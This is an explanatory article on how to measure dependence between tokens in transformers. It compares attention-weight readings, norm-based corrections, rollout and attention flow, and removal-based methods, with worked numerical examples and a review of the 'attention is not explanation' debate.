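# Measuring how tokens depend on one another in transformers: removing token information versus reading attention

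## How a transformer lets one token depend on another

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, by repeatedly updating one vector for each element. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and engineers have since applied it to speech, images, proteins and DNA. In each update, an element's vector takes in information from other elements' vectors. This lets a model fill the gap in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne" with "do" rather than "does". The verb has to agree with "pictures", three words back, so information about that word must reach the gap.

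Researchers who study the inner workings of these models want to measure how much each word contributed to what the model computed at the gap. Some use the weights with which the model combines its vectors, sometimes corrected for what the rest of the network does. Others remove a word's information and record what changes. The two groups disagree partly about arithmetic and partly about what "depend" means, so this section explains the arithmetic first.

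### From text to vectors

A transformer works on tokens, the units into which software splits the input. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, explain that text models mostly use word fragments such as "ing" or "pre", though common words are often single tokens. The vocabulary also includes a few special tokens, such as a mask token that stands in for a hidden word. In a protein model, a token usually represents one amino acid.

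The model looks up a learned vector for each token, its embedding, and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Without position information, as Phuong and Hutter note, the model would treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The original encoder had six layers, and the base version of BERT, a text model that much of this research relies on, has twelve. A token's hidden representation at a given layer is the vector at its position after that layer. Below, the target token is the one whose representation or prediction needs explaining, and a context token is any token that may have contributed to it.

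### One layer, step by step

A layer takes a row vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers for each of $n$ positions and outputs a new vector $\tilde{x}_i$ for each. The notation largely follows *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023), and the equations describe the original layer design, which BERT also uses.

Attention comes first. It runs in several parallel units, the attention heads. Each head $h$ computes three vectors from every $x_i$, using learned matrices and bias terms:

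$$q_i^h = x_i W_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k_i^h = x_i W_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v_i^h = x_i W_V^h + b_V^h$$

These are the query, the key and the value vector of position $i$. Queries and keys fix how much the target token takes from each context token, while the value vectors hold what it takes. The head forms the dot product of the target token's query with every key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$ (64 in the original model and in base BERT), and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

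$$\alpha_{i,j}^h = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_j^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i^h \cdot k_m^h / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The share $\alpha_{i,j}^h$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to context token $j$ when it updates target token $i$. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the token with the highest score raises the other two weights to about 0.73 and 0.27, even though their scores stay the same. Each weight always depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, which matters when researchers remove tokens.

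The head then adds up the value vectors, each scaled by its weight:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h v_j^h$$

To combine its $H$ heads, the layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, use an equivalent form that cuts this matrix into one block $W_O^h$ per head:

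$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h W_O^h$$

The rearrangement is convenient because it leaves exactly one term for each pair of head and context token. It also shows that the attention weight is only one factor in each term, so a large weight on a very short value vector adds very little.

Next, the residual connection adds the token's own incoming vector back in, and layer normalization rescales the sum:

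$$z_i = \mathrm{LN}(a_i + x_i), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $y$, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Because $s(y)$ is computed from the whole sum, changing one context token's contribution rescales all the others.

The last step is the feed-forward block, which has its own residual connection and normalization:

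$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{FFN}(z_i) + z_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(z) = \max(0,\, zW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

In the original model, the feed-forward block expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. The block, the residual connection, and the normalization all act on each position separately, so positions exchange information only through attention. This is the best reason to look at attention weights when measuring dependence. However, most of an encoder's parameters are in the feed-forward blocks, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out, and these blocks can amplify or suppress the information that attention brings in.

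Newer models normalize before each block instead of after it, and some, such as Llama 2, use a simpler normalization that skips subtracting the mean (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Normalizing before each block leaves the residual path uninterrupted, so the final vector at a position is the original embedding plus everything that the heads and feed-forward blocks added. A final learned matrix converts this vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

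### Which tokens may attend to which

The softmax above sums over all $n$ positions. For present purposes, the three types of transformer differ only in which positions the sum includes.

In an encoder, such as BERT, every token can attend to every other, earlier or later. In a decoder, such as GPT, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. An encoder-decoder model joins the two with cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) treats all three patterns as special cases of one attention function, with or without a mask and with one or two input sequences. According to Phuong and Hutter, encoders are typically used to classify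 text, decoders to model a sequence token by token, and encoder-decoders to turn one sequence into another, as in translation or text-to-speech.

The type of model partly determines which tokens can depend on which. In a decoder, no token's representation can depend on a later token. The type of model also determines which token is the target. An encoder fills the gap in the sentence about Martha from the vector at the mask token, and can use "not disgust Anne" as context. A decoder predicts the same verb from the vector at "Martha", the last token it has received, and can't use the words after the gap. In an encoder-decoder, dependencies on the source sequence need to be kept separate from dependencies on the output so far.

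### What "depends on" leaves open

In this sentence, "pictures" is the cue word, the word that alone determines the right answer. Even so, the claim that the gap depends on "pictures" is incomplete until three choices are fixed.

One choice in measuring dependence is where to measure the effect: in the output of a single layer at the gap, $\tilde{x}_i$, in the representation after the last layer, or in the prediction. A large effect on one need not mean a large effect on another, because later layers can undo a change, and the final matrix may be insensitive to it. The prediction also needs to be specified because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, the model divides probability among many words at once, and the score for "do" mixes grammar with meaning. Asking why the model prefers "do" to "does" isolates the grammar.

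Researchers must also choose whether to remove or trace a word at the input or the vector at its position in a later layer. At the input, the second position holds only the word "pictures". A few layers up, the vector there has absorbed information from "The", "of" and "Martha", and the vectors at those positions have absorbed information from "pictures". Deleting the vector at position two in layer eight therefore also removes information about the other words, and it may leave copies of the plural feature of "pictures" at other positions. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, criticize several earlier studies for ignoring this mixing and describing attention between mixed vectors as attention between words.

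Treating a position as its word is a fair approximation in the lower layers and a progressively looser one higher up. Brunner and colleagues tested this on BERT by training a function to map hidden vectors back to input embeddings, then checking whether the nearest embedding in the sentence belonged to the original word. Tokens largely kept their identity, though not always in the later layers. They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each hidden vector. The share from a position's own word fell steadily with depth, but that word typically remained the largest single contributor.

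Then there is the scope: one head, one layer or the whole model. Within a layer, information goes from "pictures" to the gap in a single step. Across layers it can go by way of "Martha", and a measure confined to one layer will credit "Martha" for what she passes on. Ferrando and colleagues show how such routes arise in a stripped-down model with two layers, one head per layer, and nothing but attention and residual connections. If $W^1$ and $W^2$ stand for what each head does to a vector and $W_U$ for the final matrix, the output is

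$$f(x) = xW_U + xW^1W_U + xW^2W_U + xW^1W^2W_U$$

The first term bypasses both heads, the next two pass through one head each, and the last passes through both. Each added single-head layer doubles the number of terms. For base BERT, with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer, the same count gives $13^{12}$ routes, or about 23 trillion, without counting feed-forward blocks. That is too many to inspect one by one, so whole-model measures either combine per-layer scores by some rule or change the input and measure the effect only at the output.

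### Reading a run and changing it

Even with all three choices fixed, there are two quite different kinds of number on offer. An attention weight comes from a normal run of the model, and so does the length of a weighted value vector. The effect of an intervention comes from comparing a normal run with an altered one. Ferrando and colleagues write this with the do-operator from the theory of causality:

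$$\text{effect of } c = \mathrm{diff}\Big(f(x),\; f\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(c = \tilde{h})\big)\Big)$$

Here $c$ is some quantity inside the model, $\tilde{h}$ is the value that replaces it, and diff is a measure of change, such as a difference in probability. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, an average over other inputs, the value from one other input, or the value from a run with added noise. There is thus no such thing as simply removing something from a transformer. Something always goes in its place, and the choice can change the answer. (Gradients fall somewhere in between. They leave the run as it is but estimate how the output would respond to a very small change.)

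Removing a token's information and reading a normal run can give conflicting results even when both are calculated correctly. If a component outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, replacing either input with zero leaves the output at 1, but replacing both drops it to zero. This kind of redundancy is common in language. In "Both pictures ___", for example, each of the two words signals the plural. When another token carries the same information, an unchanged prediction doesn't establish that the removed token had no influence, although Ferrando and colleagues report that this is the usual inference. Readings from a normal run have the opposite weakness, since they can overstate a token's influence by counting contributions that later layers discard.

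### Faithful to the model, or convincing to people

Such disagreements shouldn't be settled by which scores make sense to people. The standard reason is the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was right. For example, a measure that always highlighted the grammatical subject would look excellent on the sentence about Martha, even if the model picked "do" merely because "do" is common.

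Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending and believes a persuasive but false explanation of it. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could recognize a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need one.

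It is less clear what should replace it. Scores that rank tokens by importance rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. In the "Both pictures" case, the contributions are not independent. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption, and they doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, so they call for judging degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, each with its own assumptions and with results that can vary by task and model.

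### Three positions

Researchers have taken three positions on how to measure dependence between tokens.

- **Read attention.** Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information, and its weights are numbers the model itself computes and uses. They come free with every run.
- **Correct attention.** A weight says little without the vector it multiplies and the residual connection, normalization and feed-forward block that follow. The remedy is to work these into the score, still without disturbing the run.
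- **Remove information.** To say that one token depends on another is to say that something would change without it, so the direct test is to take the information away, at the input or inside a layer.

*Transformer-specific Interpretability* (Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) groups methods by whether they exploit the transformer's structure, rather than by whether they remove information or read attention. It therefore places Value Zeroing, which sets a token's value vectors to zero inside a layer, with corrected attention and not with generic occlusion, which hides parts of the input. But Value Zeroing alters the computation, so as evidence of dependence it belongs with the removal methods.

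## Reading dependence from attention weights

One reason to read dependence from attention weights is that positions exchange information only through attention. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) add in *What Does BERT Look At?* that a weight has a clear meaning, which is how much one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another. Small weights are also informative, because a context token that gets a weight near zero from every head in a layer can contribute very little directly, unless its value vectors are unusually long.

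Attention weights also take little computation to obtain. For a passage of 128 tokens, one run of base BERT produces about 2.4 million of them, covering every pair of tokens in all 144 heads. Removing each token in turn would take another 128 runs, and some removal methods need far more. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a removal method that needs less computation, puts the number of runs for two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, at several hundred thousand. Reading the weights also avoids having to choose what to put in a removed token's place.

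Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that attention must play a part in a transformer's answers, because the model does better than its feed-forward blocks alone would. This shows that the attention layers matter as a whole, but not that a token with twice the weight matters twice as much, or even that it matters more. Most of the evidence is about whether a token's weight reflects how much it matters.

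### What attention heads attend to

Early studies of BERT and GPT-2 looked for patterns in the attention weights of individual heads. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that some heads attend based on token position. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five did so for the next token.

The attention of other heads matches grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues treated the word that received the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction of its grammatical partner. For direct objects, the best head identified the correct verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a baseline that always chose the word at the best fixed distance. For determiners such as "the", the best head identified the correct noun 94.3% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. BERT had learned this from raw text, without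 grammatical labels. But across all relations, the best single head scored only 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head beat the fixed-distance baseline by only 0.2 percentage points.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the small version of GPT-2, a decoder. They measured the share of each head's attention that connects grammatically related words, and found that it peaks in the middle layers. Attention spans the longest distances in the deepest layers. But the head with the highest share in the model attends to the previous token, whatever it is. Neighbouring tokens in their corpus have a 42% chance of being grammatically related, so this head's share is 42% even though it doesn't respond to content.

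In both models, much of the attention goes to tokens that contribute little. Over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which marks the end of a text. In GPT-2, an average of 57% goes to the first token, and Vig and Belinkov left this share out of their analysis. Such a token is now called an attention sink. A head's weights have to sum to 1, so the attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head. Clark and colleagues suggest that heads then use the separator as a "no-op", to do nothing. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. The gradients support this reading. From layer 5 on, a small change in the attention to the separator would barely change BERT's output, even though many of the model's largest weights belong to that token.

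In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for heads whose attention reflects who does or feels what in a sentence, such as the link between "agitated" and "he" in "He was becoming agitated". They found two such heads among the 144. They then disabled heads one at a time by giving every token the same weight. Disabling either of those two heads did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks for which they had fine-tuned BERT. Disabling every head in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

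So a head's weights can match the meaning of a sentence even when the model's answer doesn't depend on them. Clark and colleagues anticipated this, writing that they wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, and that a head which tracks grammar is an interesting finding even if the model doesn't always use it. The head studies are good evidence of what a model has learned, but much weaker evidence of which tokens a particular prediction depends on.

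### The dispute over attention as explanation

Whether attention explains predictions became a dispute in its own right with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Almost none of the early evidence came from transformers. Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text in order and carries a running state from token to token. One attention layer then averaged the states into a single vector, which the network used to make its prediction. Such a model has one set of attention weights per text and no later layers in which information from different tokens could mix further.

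Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the correlation between attention and the effect of leaving words out was about 0.3. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they usually found some. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" produced the same prediction.

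Shuffling the weights did change the positive predictions when the task was to recognize diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. The correlations were also much higher when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately. On the film reviews, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the correlations were lower with the recurrent network because it mixes information across words. Its state at "waste" may contain information from the entire review, so the weight on that state can't be read as a weight on the word.

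Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether attention weights rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in the hierarchical recurrent models, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the test texts.

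Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients required fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing. Serrano and Smith noted that multi-head attention and self-attention, which transformers use, might behave differently.

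In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with experiments on the same kind of recurrent classifier. They objected mainly to the swapped weights, which Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text, without using the parts of the network that compute attention weights. The trained model never produced those weights, and perhaps no trained model would. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one ("existence does not entail exclusivity").

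They proposed several other tests. One fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained the model. On two news datasets the score barely changed (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them), so those tasks don't need attention and can't show whether it explains anything. Another test gave the recurrent network's weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. They also managed to train whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and the simpler model usually did worse with them than with the originals. On film reviews its score fell from 0.905 to 0.700, although on a task about types of anaemia it stayed the same.

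The reply is convincing about the swapped weights. A total of 10 can come from 4 and 6 or from 5 and 5, but that doesn't make it false that a particular total came from 4 and 6. The borrowed-weights test is harder to interpret. It shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but the original network didn't necessarily rely on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the weak correlations, and said they found that part of Jain and Wallace's case convincing.

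By 2022 the literature had grown enough to warrant an introduction to the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022). For transformers, the early experiments support a narrower conclusion than the papers' titles suggest. They give good reason to distrust weights on vectors that already mix many tokens, as in a transformer's upper layers. They don't test the lowest layer, where each vector still represents one token, or the way many heads and layers combine.

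### Different weights, the same output

Brunner and colleagues raised a mathematical objection that does apply to transformers: a head's output doesn't always determine its attention weights. For one target token, let $a$ be the row of $n$ attention weights in a head, and let $T$ be a matrix whose rows are the value vectors after the output projection, $t_j = v_j W_O$. The head contributes

$$aT = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j t_j$$

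Each value vector has only $d_v$ numbers (64 in base BERT), so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ can be linearly independent. If the sequence has more than $d_v$ tokens, some rows are combinations of others. There are then at least $n - d_v$ independent directions $b$ for which $bT = 0$, and adding any of them to the weights changes nothing:

$$(a + b)T = aT + bT = aT$$

The new weights must still be valid attention weights, so they have to sum to 1 and can't be negative. To keep the sum at 1, the entries of $b$ must sum to zero. This adds one condition and leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions. The softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step along $b$ keeps them all positive. In base BERT, the proof therefore guarantees alternative weights for any sequence of 66 tokens or more. At 512 tokens, the weights can move in at least 447 independent directions without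 changing the head's output or anything the model computes from it.

Suppose that each value vector is a single number and that three context tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 1, and their difference is a multiple of $b = (1, -2, 1)$. How far the weights can move without changing the output depends on where they start. From (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), no weight can change by more than 0.02 without some weight turning negative. Brunner and colleagues note this exception and say that there may be almost no room for alternative weights when nearly all the attention is on one token.

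The proof shows that the size of a weight doesn't measure the size of its effect, since large changes in the weights may have no effect at all. But the weights in a given run aren't arbitrary, because the queries and keys determine them completely, and anyone who runs the model can read them off. The weights can't be worked out from the output, but reading attention doesn't require that. The proof's guarantee also doesn't cover short sentences such as the example about Martha, which has far fewer than 64 tokens.

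*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that Brunner and colleagues consider how a head mixes values but not how it computes the attention weights. The size of the key vectors also affects whether the output determines the weights.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts from the weights whatever part has no influence on the output:

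$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(a)$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the set of all $b$ with $bT = 0$. In BERT, effective attention lacks the peak that raw attention has at the separator token in the middle layers, as expected under the no-op account. The correlation between raw and effective attention was perfect for passages of fewer than 64 tokens and declined as passages grew longer.

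However, effective attention may not reflect how much each token actually contributed to a head's output. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights have the effective attention (0, 0.2, 0.4), the smallest set of coefficients that produces an output of 1. With the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the middle token contributed 0.6 of that output and the last token 0.4, but their contributions would be 0.2 and 0.8 according to effective attention. Multiplying each actual weight by its value vector gives the actual contributions, even when other weights would produce the same output.

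Effective attention can also contain negative numbers, and it need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher consider this a serious defect in an explanation. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the part of the attention weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. They claim to prove that the result is always a set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and report that replacing one efficient attention with another changes a model's predictions. The sum does stay at 1, but the proof that no weight is negative doesn't seem to hold in general. For the values 0, 1 and 2 and the attention weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), efficient attention is about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

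### Following attention through the layers

None of this deals with mixing across layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addresses this with two methods that trace attention back to the input tokens. Both use only the attention weights and a simple adjustment for the residual connection.

They start by averaging the attention matrices of all heads in a layer. Call the result $W$, with one row per target token. The layer adds each token's old vector to what attention brings in, so if the vectors themselves stood in for the value vectors, the layer would compute $V + WV = (W + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving this makes each row sum to 1 again:

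$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the input:

$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of target token $i$ that rollout traces back to input token $j$. It is calculated by multiplying the weights along each route between the two tokens and adding up the products.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens, "pictures", "Martha" and the gap. In the first layer, let the averaged attention be

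$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

with rows and columns in the order of the tokens and the smallest weights rounded to zero. In the second layer, let the gap give weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Averaging with the identity matrix turns these into 0.15, 0.3 and 0.55. Rollout's score for "pictures" is then

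$$0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

The middle term represents information about "pictures" that reached the gap through "Martha". The same calculation gives "Martha" 0.29, so "pictures" now scores higher, although last-layer attention from the gap to "Martha" was twice that to "pictures".

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as a capacity, and computes the largest flow that could pass between the target and each input token. A route can carry only as much as its smallest capacity. In the example, the three routes from the gap to "pictures" carry 0.15, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.65. In deeper models, routes can share connections, so finding the largest flow takes a maximum-flow algorithm. The scores don't sum to 1 because attention flow computes each token's score separately.

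| Scores for the gap | "pictures" | "Martha" | gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the second layer | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Flow | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Rollout, with a residual share of 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

Rollout and flow both assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer and for every token. In a real layer, the balance depends on the lengths of the two vectors that the layer adds together. In the last row, the residual connection contributes 90% instead of 50%, and "Martha" overtakes "pictures" again, although the attention weights are unchanged. Both methods also leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions and offer the scores as a diagnostic tool.

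Their main test used a small six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. Raw attention from the token used for the prediction correlated with gradients at 0.53 in the first layer but at around zero in the third and fourth, where it had become almost uniform. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Rollout and flow, which trace attention through the layers, also agreed better than raw attention with the effect of blanking out words. On a sentiment classifier based on a smaller version of BERT, they had almost no advantage over raw attention, and none of the three correlated with gradients above 0.14.

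Both methods have problems outside encoders. In a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the scores are biased towards the beginning of the text. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for this first. Rollout performed poorly when *AtMan* adapted it to generative decoders. Its mean average precision on a question-answering dataset was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the method that *AtMan* proposes. *AtMan* left flow out of the comparison because it requires too much computation on large models. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the work grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so ten times as many tokens take 10,000 times as long.

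Rollout is still used, and its defenders now describe more precisely what it measures. Each row of $A$ consists of non-negative shares that sum to 1, so $A$ is the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from state to state with fixed probabilities. Rollout gives the exact probability that a walker who starts at the target token in the top layer and steps down one layer at a time ends at each input token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to regression models, therefore uses "influence" and "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, and says that neither term describes how the model's hidden vectors evolve.

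*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes a bolder case for rollout in an image classifier. It argues that information from the parts of an image reaches the final classification through the attention matrices, so rollout, which multiplies those matrices, should reflect the model's workings more closely than gradient methods do. This is reasonable for the attention half of each matrix, but the other half is a constant of 0.5 that the user sets regardless of what the model computes. The paper also notes that rollout does not depend on which class the model scores highest. In the sentence about Martha, "pictures" would get the same score whether the question was why the model ranks "do" above "does" or above "will".

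## Correcting attention weights with the rest of the layer

Rollout sets the residual connection's share to one half because attention weights hold no information about it. Researchers who correct attention weights get this information from the vectors that the layer adds up, which can be computed from the same run. They argue that an attention weight is only one factor in each of these vectors, and that the other factor varies too much to ignore.

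With the heads added together, context token $j$ gives target token $i$ the vector

$$u_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, v_j^h W_O^h, \qquad a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The methods below differ in how far through the layer they follow these vectors and how they reduce each vector to a single score.

### The length of the value vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes the simplest score, the length (or norm) of the vector, $\lVert u_{i\leftarrow j} \rVert$. In a single head, this is the attention weight times the length of the value vector after the output projection. Suppose a head gives the separator token a weight of 0.7 and "pictures" a weight of 0.2, and their projected value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The weighted vectors then have lengths of 0.07 and 0.4, so "pictures" contributes almost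 six times as much as the separator with less than a third of the weight.

The norm score $\lVert u_{i\leftarrow j} \rVert$ is also exactly how far the attention output moves when $u_{i\leftarrow j}$ is removed from the sum and everything else is left unchanged. At this point in the layer, reading the score from an unmodified run therefore gives the same number as removing the token's information. The two measurements differ only further on, where later components respond to the change.

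The correction makes a difference within a head only if the projected value vectors differ in length. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in base BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation averaged 22% of the mean. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

The lengths also tend to offset the weights for the tokens that receive the most attention. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for the classification token at the start of the text, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. By the norm score, the separator contributes little even where it receives most of BERT's attention. This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads attend to the separator in order to do nothing, and it explains how they can do nothing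 even though their weights must sum to 1.

Common words show a similar pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with 1 for the most common, and compared the ranks with each token's average weight and average vector length. The correlation was 0.75 with length but only 0.06 with weight. A word such as "the" can therefore receive as much attention as a rare word while passing on a much shorter vector. Special tokens and punctuation account for some of this, but without them the correlation was still 0.69 with length, compared with 0.28 for weight. Kobayashi and colleagues think this is because very common words do little to help BERT predict hidden words in training. Shortening their value vectors is a convenient way to discount them because, unlike lowering their weights, it doesn't change how much attention other tokens receive.

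They also tested the score on a German-to-English translation model, comparing it with a known word alignment (which German word corresponds to which English one). Earlier studies had found that cross-attention weights gave noisy alignments, and the norm scores gave more accurate ones. When the decoder had just received "a" and was about to produce "student", the earlier layers focused on "ein" and the later ones on "Schüler". Some of the apparent noise may thus come from the choice of target, since a decoder position represents both the word it has received and the word it is about to predict, and a measure of dependence can match one but not the other.

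### How much context a layer adds

The next steps in the layer are the residual connection and normalization. The residual connection is easy to include, since it is one more term in the sum and belongs to the target token. Normalization looks harder, because its standard deviation depends on all the terms together. In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues showed that it can still be split exactly. If $y$ is the sum and $y_j$ are its terms, then

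$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

The split works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and all the terms share the divisor $s(y)$. It is exact for the actual run, but it doesn't predict what would happen without a token, since $s(y)$ would change.

Let $t_{i\leftarrow j}$ be the vector from token $j$ after this normalization. For the target token itself, $t_{i\leftarrow i}$ combines the residual connection with whatever the token takes from itself through attention. Kobayashi and colleagues define the context-mixing ratio as

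$$r_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} t_{i\leftarrow j} \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} t_{i\leftarrow j} \big\rVert + \lVert t_{i\leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

A ratio of 0.5 means the context and the token's own vector contribute equally, which is roughly what rollout assumes. The measured ratio was much lower in both BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained differently.

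| Average context-mixing ratio | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's fixed residual share | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted value vectors and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Individual tokens varied widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in base BERT with the full calculation. The average stayed low across 32 models and four datasets, although models with fewer layers mixed more (37% in BERT-tiny, against 15% in BERT-large).

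Kobayashi and colleagues trace the low ratio to several causes. In the larger models, the value and output projections shorten their input vectors, by an estimated 12% in base BERT and 20% in BERT-large. In the smallest models, which mix more, the projections lengthen them. Much of the attention also goes to tokens with short value vectors. The learned scaling $\gamma$ in the normalization also seems to shrink the attention output more than the residual.

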